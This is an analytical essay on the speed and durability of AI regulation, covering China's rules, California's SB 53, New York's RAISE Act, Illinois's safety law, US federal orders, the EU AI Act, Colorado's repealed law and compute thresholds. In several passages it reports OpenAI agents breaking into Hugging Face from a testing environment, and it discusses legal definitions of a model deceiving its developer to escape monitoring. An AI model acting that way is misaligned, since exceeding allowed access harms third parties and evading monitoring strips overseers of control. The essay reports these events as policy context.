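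China had binding rules for generative AI in force eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. In its first attempt, five days before the release, the country's internet regulator had issued rules on "deep synthesis," an official term for AI-generated media, that required providers to label synthetic content (Neuillé 2025, *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*). Neuillé considers the earlier rules a striking case of rapid obsolescence, since the technology spread so widely within months that even their terminology was out of date.

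The case can also support early action. The Chinese regulator replaced a poorly fitting rule in under a year, and in the two-period example an early rule does much better when the government can correct it quickly. But the regulator could write both sets of rules without a vote in a legislature, and few democracies give an agency that much freedom.

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 delayed California's response to AI by a year. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the experts Newsom had convened published their final report in June. SB 53 passed the Senate in May and the Assembly in September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a page from a bill-tracking service. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

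California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework showing how they have incorporated recognized standards and best practices (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, and has a state department recommend updates every year. A California State Assembly analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor," SB 1047. Someone who thought SB 1047 was badly designed would therefore consider the extra year worthwhile, while someone who supported it would see a year's delay that produced a narrower law.

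New York's legislature took only about three months to pass the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December 19, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed on the condition that legislators immediately amend it, a practice she has used actively, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposed amendments as a complete rewrite, although legislators won back some of what they had lost.

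Hochul's stated objection was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, says the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. That is 22 months after the first bill. The legislature's original work took about three of those months, negotiating and amending the text took another nine and a half, and companies then got nine months to prepare.

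Illinois acted fastest once it had other states' laws to copy. SB 315 began in January 2025 as an amendment to a predatory lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy. Senators later replaced the entire text with an AI safety law and passed it on May 21, 2026. The General Assembly completed passage eight days later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, less than seven weeks after the Senate vote. But legislators had earlier work to build on. A bill with the same title had already been pending, and the Senate sent it back to committee the day after passing SB 315, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* page. Legislators also modeled SB 315 on the laws in California and New York, according to Capitol News Illinois.

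The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. These developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

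Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum first fine would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The law's effect will probably depend more on what the audits reveal than on the fines.

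Illinois enacted its law in weeks, but the main requirements will take almost 18 months to come into force. Auditors and companies need some of that time. But Pritzker signed the law 15 days before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the law won't require any audits until 2028.

### A law in force can still miss its target

Even a law that has taken effect may not cover the incident people are worried about. The Illinois law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injured nobody might not meet either test.

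In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to convene experts on AI oversight. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the experts had two months to produce a guide. They would consider stationing independent auditors inside frontier companies and updating the state's definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control "such as the Hugging Face attack."

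Enforcement of SB 53 has so far been less visible than its passage. In February 2026, six weeks after it took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low floor because it basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its own choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

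By November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The suit also accuses OpenAI of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Bonta sued within four months of learning about the break-in, using legal theories much older than SB 53.

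### The federal government in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, federal politicians argued mainly about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. A budget bill would have imposed a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. On December 11, President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast. Its stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Eight days after the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a state AI transparency law.

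A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to win in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard instead.

The following month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations. The model is notably good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. The law firm A&O Shearman says Mythos and a rival model from OpenAI reshaped the administration's approach. Trump planned to sign a broad order on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects." His former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

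The federal government responded to Mythos in about two months, with an order that Trump signed on June 2. The order lets developers give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before a broader release. However, the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) emphasizes that participation is voluntary, and Mitchell notes that the order requires no license or permit.

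Two days after the order, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of stronger legislation. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and make them liable for up to $1 million a day for violations. It would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years, but not laws on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, calling preemption a "generational mistake."

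Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. They had been drafting legislation since at least the spring, so the bill's introduction two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in shows very little about how fast Congress reacts to an incident. The bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk," according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This emergency power is the provision most relevant to patient stewardship, because it would let the government hold a strong measure in reserve and use it quickly.

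On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control over frontier models: companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

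Five days later Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy, led by the director of national intelligence and three other senior officials. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027.

Democrats then won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the midterm elections. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

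The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto. Keith reports that at a panel in December, neither Utah's Doug Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. If they are slightly too pessimistic, and Trump signs a law in December 2027 that gives companies nine months to prepare, as New York did, it would take effect in September 2028, about 29 months after the release of Mythos.

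### Preemption as a ceiling or a floor

Preemption determines whether faster governments can act while slower ones are still deciding. The June draft would have barred states from regulating AI development more strictly than federal law did. If a new danger appeared during the three years and federal law didn't cover it, states would have had to wait for Congress, which has been much slower than they have. Under Trahan's revision, companies would have to meet the national requirements everywhere, and states could still demand more.

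The best argument for a federal ceiling on state AI laws is that state laws can conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. Small companies suffer most because they can't afford to have lawyers analyze the laws of 50 states. The association estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

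The frontier safety laws are a weak example of the problem. They apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and legislators in New York and Illinois deliberately copied much of California's language. Illinois will also accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, as long as that law includes independent audits. Conflicts are more likely among the many other state bills on AI. The association counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

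### Quick promises and slow laws

Voluntary measures have consistently come sooner than binding ones. President Biden obtained safety commitments from leading companies in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release and a month before China's binding rules took effect. Trump's order came two months after Mythos, and the Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. The state laws took about two years from first bill to entry into force, except in Illinois, which took less time because it could copy the other states.

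A voluntary agreement needs support only from those who sign it, and they can leave out anything they would refuse to do. Executive action is easy to undo. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Promises may still make later laws easier to pass. Crowell & Moring notes that the FRONTIER Act contains many of the Accord's principles, including outside evaluation and strong corporate governance. A company that has already hired an auditor has less reason to fight a bill that requires one. But opponents of legislation can also cite the Accord, and its text says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time."

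On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate," but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

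Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months to go from proposal to entry into force, even though EU members already shared a legislature. A global framework by November 2027 is therefore plausible only if it requires much less than the AI Act does, or if governments are much more frightened than they were in 2021.

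### How far AI moves during a lag

Whether two years is slow depends on how much the technology changes in the meantime. The best-known measure of that change is METR's time horizon. An AI agent with a one-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A METR update in January 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

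If an ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a lag of *L* months. With a doubling time of six months, a 12-month lag allows two doublings, or a fourfold increase. A 40-month lag allows six and two-thirds doublings, or about a hundredfold increase.

| Lag | Example | Growth if the ability doubles every 6 months | Growth if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
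| 4 months | Hugging Face announcement to California's lawsuit | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 8.5 months | ChatGPT to China's rules | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 12 months | Veto of SB 1047 to signing of SB 53 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 23 months | California's first bill to SB 53 in force | 14 times | 200 times |
| 40 months | Proposal of the EU AI Act to its entry into force | 100 times | 10,000 times |

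The three-month figure comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each of eight tasks, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That trend is less than a year old, so the last entries in the column only illustrate the arithmetic. But even a short trend in this ability deserves attention, because better AI research could speed up progress in other areas.

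The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5 percent when the research group Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The federal government took about as long to get from the Senate's vote on the moratorium to the Accord. Congress passed no law on frontier safety during those 14 months.

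These figures also make it easier to judge Fiefia's remark that three years is a lifetime in AI. At a six-month doubling time, a three-year preemption would last for six doublings, a 64-fold change. State legislators would have to wait through that much change in the models even if they discovered after one year that the federal law was missing something important.

### Why capability is an imperfect yardstick

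The danger from AI doesn't rise in proportion to its time horizon, which measures performance on software tasks. An agent that can finish an eight-hour task instead of a two-hour one may be much more useful to an ordinary programmer but only slightly more useful to a thief. The harm also depends on how many people have access to a model and how well potential victims have protected themselves. Mythos could exploit serious software flaws in April, but only about 50 organizations had it, with about 200 due to have it in June. Anthropic's decision about access mattered as much as the model's ability. Many harms also arise only through deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

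Danger can also rise suddenly while AI capabilities improve steadily. A model that can complete nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack might be of little use to someone who can't do the tenth, and the next model might do all ten. A government that looked only at the average rate of progress would underestimate the increase in danger. Capability is at least a useful warning sign for the risk of losing control of AI, since METR considered that risk low for Anthropic's models in mid-2026 mainly because the models weren't capable enough.

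How long a rule stays useful also depends on what it requires. A duty to report accidents within 72 hours works about as well for a model that is ten times as capable, as long as the definition of an accident is broad enough. A rule that names a particular technique, or sets a threshold in arithmetic operations, can become obsolete much sooner. Legislators who expect a long lag therefore have reason to favor duties that don't depend on the features of today's models.

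Existing law can also reduce the harm from a lag, as Dickinson and Rinehart argue. The arithmetic measures how outdated a government's understanding of the technology may become during a lag, but estimating the damage requires much more information.

### What makes governments faster or slower

Visible incidents have sped up government responses. California had spent months on bills to regulate AI auditors before the summer of 2026. Governor Newsom signed two of them on September 9, and nine days later he issued an order that moved up some of their deadlines by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The order cited the Hugging Face attack. Since he could shorten the timetable so easily, the original delay was at least partly a choice.

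The speed gained this way depends on publicity as well as danger. OpenAI's break-in had a named victim, and the company announced it. A failure that stays inside a company produces no hearings or orders, however serious it is. Reporting requirements are more valuable for this reason, because they can prompt officials to act before there is a victim.

Using existing legal powers saves governments even more time than publicity does. On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, state attorneys general sent the company a joint letter faulting it for failing to confirm that its testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the beginning of October (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). California Attorney General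 Bonta didn't need new legislation to do this. But a lawsuit filed within four months can take years to produce a judgment, and the judgment would bind only OpenAI.

At the federal level, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November 2026 to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips through overseas data centers. Commerce could write a binding rule without a new act of Congress because it already had authority over exports. It has no comparable authority to suspend a dangerous model, which is why the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would matter.

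Elections are a slower influence, though possibly a larger one. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't separate voters thinking about frontier safety from those thinking about electricity bills. The effect may appear first in the states, where Democrats gained full control of six more governments and attorney general offices in five states, giving the party more officials who can use existing powers immediately.

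Industry pressure often weakens or delays government action, as the changes to the RAISE Act and the postponement of Trump's May order suggest. Pritzker blamed Congress's inaction on members who are "captive to special interests." Outsiders can't easily prove that, and companies can have good objections to a badly drafted bill. Congress also faces internal obstacles. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, has left open the possibility of a special AI committee, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdictions.

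Some of the delay comes from work that legislatures can't do by passing a bill. Schruers said lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure. Someone then has to train auditors and find enough who are independent of the companies they examine. California's new laws originally required AI auditors to register by January 2029, but they don't require any developer to get an audit. Newsom can move the deadline forward, but auditors would still need time to gain experience.

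## Have early rules held up?

In the two-period example, an early rule that stopped only half the damage did worse than waiting, and much worse if the legislature was slow to repair it. The value of acting early therefore depends a good deal on how well early AI rules have fitted the technology and how quickly lawmakers could correct them. The European Union and Colorado each passed a broad AI law in 2024 and changed it in 2026, before its main duties had begun.

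### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets a loan, or acting as a safety component in a medical device. A chatbot would mainly have to make clear that it was a machine. Most other software would face no new duties.

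Regulating AI by its use works well if a system has one purpose. The maker of a résumé-screening tool knows it will affect people's jobs. The developer of a large language model doesn't know whether customers will use it to screen résumés, write poems or look for software flaws, and the EU's 2021 proposal put no specific duties on that developer. EU governments had begun to discuss general-purpose systems before ChatGPT's release, but negotiators agreed on rules for them only in December 2023, a year after the release. France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding rules for these models a few weeks before the agreement.

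The final act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers must document how a model works, inform the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model is capable enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

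The EU therefore missed the most important development in AI when it designed the law, as opponents of early rules would expect. It could add the missing rules only because it hadn't yet passed the law. A faster legislature would have had a law in force in 2022 and would then have had to amend it.

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start on different dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current schedule.

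| Part of the act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
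| Ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, and for child sexual abuse material | Not in the 2024 act | December 2, 2026 |

The delayed rules are the high-risk duties, which were the center of the 2021 design. By December 2027, more than six and a half years will have passed since the proposal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, attributes them to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The act requires a company's system to be accurate and robust, and the standards are supposed to explain how to show that it is. The EU concluded that without the standards, compliance would cost so much more that the original date was no longer justified.

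The Commission proposed the delay on November 19, 2025. It wanted the duties to start once standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline.

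Correcting the act took about eight months, compared with 40 months to pass it. That is much faster than the decades courts took to narrow the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the correction postponed a duty, which was easy because the affected companies wanted the delay and nobody had to agree on a better duty.

The new ban is more impressive. The Commission hadn't proposed it, and legislators added it after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. They could act quickly because the AI Act already had a list of forbidden practices, with fines and authorities to enforce it. Tokson and colleagues expected that having a law to amend would bring this advantage.

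The 16-month delay also exempts some products that the original schedule would have covered. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Most AI companies revise their software often, so many of these exemptions may not last long, but companies now have a reason to leave an old hiring tool unchanged.

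Supporters of the amendment point to its benefits and don't describe it as an admission that the act was a mistake. Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, said in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* that it would provide legal certainty and make the EU more competitive. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, emphasized the new ban, which in his view gives authorities the tools to act when companies don't (quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). A critic can answer that the EU set a deadline for the duties before anyone knew how to comply with them. The regulation itself states that the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

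The critic is right about the timetable. No one knows yet whether the duties themselves fit, because no company has had to follow them. Legislators wrote the rules for general-purpose models last, after ChatGPT came out, and those rules started on time, which supports waiting until a technology is visible. But they could start as early as August 2025 only because a law was already halfway through the legislature when ChatGPT came out. The EU also has an AI Office with staff and legal powers over these models, which it would probably not have if it had waited to begin.

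### Colorado replaces its law before using it

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act on May 17, 2024, but publicly asked legislators to revisit it. The act covered decisions about jobs, housing, health care, education and loans, much like the EU's list of high-risk uses. AI developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully disadvantages people because of race, sex or a similar characteristic. The businesses also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year, and report any discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

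The act was due to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular 2025 session, and a special session that summer only moved the date to June 30, 2026. In April 2026, xAI sued, claiming that parts of the act violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the original act never took effect.

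The replacement focuses on individual decisions and drops the general duty of care, the risk management program, the annual assessments and the reports to the attorney general. From January 1, 2027, a business must tell people before using an automated system to help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. People can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overrule the system, to the extent commercially reasonable.

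Observers disagree about how much Colorado gave up. In *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker calls the repeal the "clearest case study in global AI regulatory retrenchment," but warns that some of the new duties may be harder to carry out than the old ones. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) treats the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. The privacy group EPIC objects that legislators removed important safety and testing requirements, and that many of the businesses most likely to use these systems are exempt from what remains.

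The new law may well be more useful to a rejected job applicant, because an explanation and a second look help that person more than an assessment in a company's files. But discrimination is often visible only in the figures for a whole group. If a tool rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men, each rejected woman could get a plausible explanation and never learn about the pattern. The annual assessments might have revealed it. Colorado dropped much of what Casper and colleagues would call the evidence-producing part of its law.

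Business groups also object to the narrower law. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It complained that the state had published no estimate of what the rules would cost. Without one, it is also hard to judge how much money companies wasted preparing for the 2024 act.

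Colorado adopted the final rules in November, but enforcement may still start late. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law. If it does, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until two weeks after the court rules on the request, under a court order described in Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

Opponents of early rules can point to two years of argument and legal expense over an act that protected nobody. The strongest reply is that Colorado's legislators got rid of the act before it could do much damage beyond the cost of preparing for it. That weakens Rinehart's case for waiting, which depends on laws being hard to undo.

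However, the repeal is weak evidence about whether the act suited the technology. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's own delay. Political opposition of that kind can defeat even a well-designed act. The act also never took effect, so Colorado has no evidence to offer other states on whether it would have reduced discrimination.

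### What a computing threshold misses

Several newer laws cover the models that take the most computation to train, rather than listing uses. For most language models, the first stage of training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (a weight that training adjusts) for each token (a short piece of text). A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations. That is just under the threshold of 10^26 in the California, New York and Illinois laws and the proposed FRONTIER Act.

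A threshold like this has practical advantages. The developer can estimate the number before training starts, officials don't need to agree on what makes a model dangerous, and small companies can't afford a training run large enough to cross it. For a few years it also picked out the most capable models fairly well.

It no longer does. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added on X that many had used far fewer and that outsiders tend to overestimate the amount, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An earlier sign came from OpenAI, whose GPT-5 took less computation in the first stage of training than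 its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

A law's coverage depends on its definitions. California's SB 53 counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by the developer toward its threshold, so a company can't stay under it by moving work to a later stage. But the main duties concern models above the threshold. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model, and it must report only incidents involving such models.

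Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer in California. Kaplan wrote "most," which implies that some models exceeded the threshold, and one is enough to qualify. The law would still not require a release report for a Claude model below the threshold, even if it were the most capable model on the market. If that model escaped its developer's control and injured someone, the law wouldn't require an incident report either. A competitor whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53. Companies may report voluntarily, and Anthropic already publishes a lot about its smaller models.

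Unlike California's wording, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distillation if the computation cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. SB 1047, as first introduced in California, went further and covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators removed that wording before passing the bill.

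The EU's threshold is less likely to miss a capable model. It is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and the count includes computation used to generate artificial training data. A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can dispute this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Some of the Claude models that fall outside the American definitions may therefore fall under the European one, though Anthropic's phrase "far fewer" doesn't specify how many.

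A fixed threshold also becomes less strict with time. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today could be matched in under eight months by one that takes fewer than 10^26, and in about two years and nine months by one that falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25. California took 23 months, from February 2024 to January 2026, to get from its first bill to a law in force. At this rate, a threshold of 10^26 would have had to fall to about 1.2 × 10^25 over that period to keep covering models of the same ability.

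The case for using such thresholds as a stopgap was that registering a harmless model by mistake does little damage. Kaplan's disclosure concerns the opposite mistake, failing to register a frontier model, which leaves officials without the information the law was supposed to provide.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. It reflects gains in efficiency that a count of operations doesn't capture. For that reason, a METR researcher, speaking personally, considers it a much better guide than computation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But developers use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their results difficult to compare.

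Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from his essay for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of overall capability, while o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A legal limit at 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable o3.

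Legislators could avoid the problem by regulating companies instead of individual models. Some duties in the American laws already apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If such a company had to report on its most capable models however it trained them, better algorithms wouldn't weaken the rule. A revenue threshold would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing yet, so legislators might want to count research spending too.

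### DNA, ozone and online platforms

Existing AI laws are too new to show whether early rules hold up. Rules for older technologies have longer track records, and people on both sides of the timing debate cite them.

| Technology | Trigger | Rule | Who had to agree | First major revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' public letter, July 1974 | US research guidelines, June 1976 | Leading biologists and one funding agency | 1978, by the same agency |
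| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Report of the Antarctic ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987, in force January 1989 | About two dozen governments at first | 1990, by the member countries |
| Online platforms | Court ruling against Prodigy, May 1995 | Section 230, February 1996 | Congress and the president | 2018, by a new act of Congress |

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone the most worrying experiments. This voluntary moratorium lasted until about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions where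 the estimated danger was greater. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, and a few had to wait.

The US National Institutes of Health turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The agency paid for much of the research, so it could enforce them by withdrawing funding. Its scientists also tested one of the feared hazards. They put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious than the virus itself. The agency began loosening the guidelines in 1978 and continued into the 1980s.

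The recombinant DNA case is close to the best row of the two-period example, in which a government acts early and relaxes the rule when the danger turns out to be small. The strict phase was short, though critics object that scientists lost time to a danger that was never there. Strict rules might have lasted longer if Congress had passed one of the recombinant DNA bills it considered in 1977, because loosening a statute would have required another vote, whereas the agency could rewrite its own guidelines. The guidelines also created local safety committees, which still review such experiments at American universities.

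The ozone case began with a much longer wait. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but there was no international limit. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were the cause.

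The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak, requiring developed countries to cut CFC consumption by only half by the late 1990s. But it included procedures for revision. Scientific panels had to review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority could tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty, even for countries that voted against the change. Adding a new chemical still required countries to ratify an amendment. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. They also created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes.

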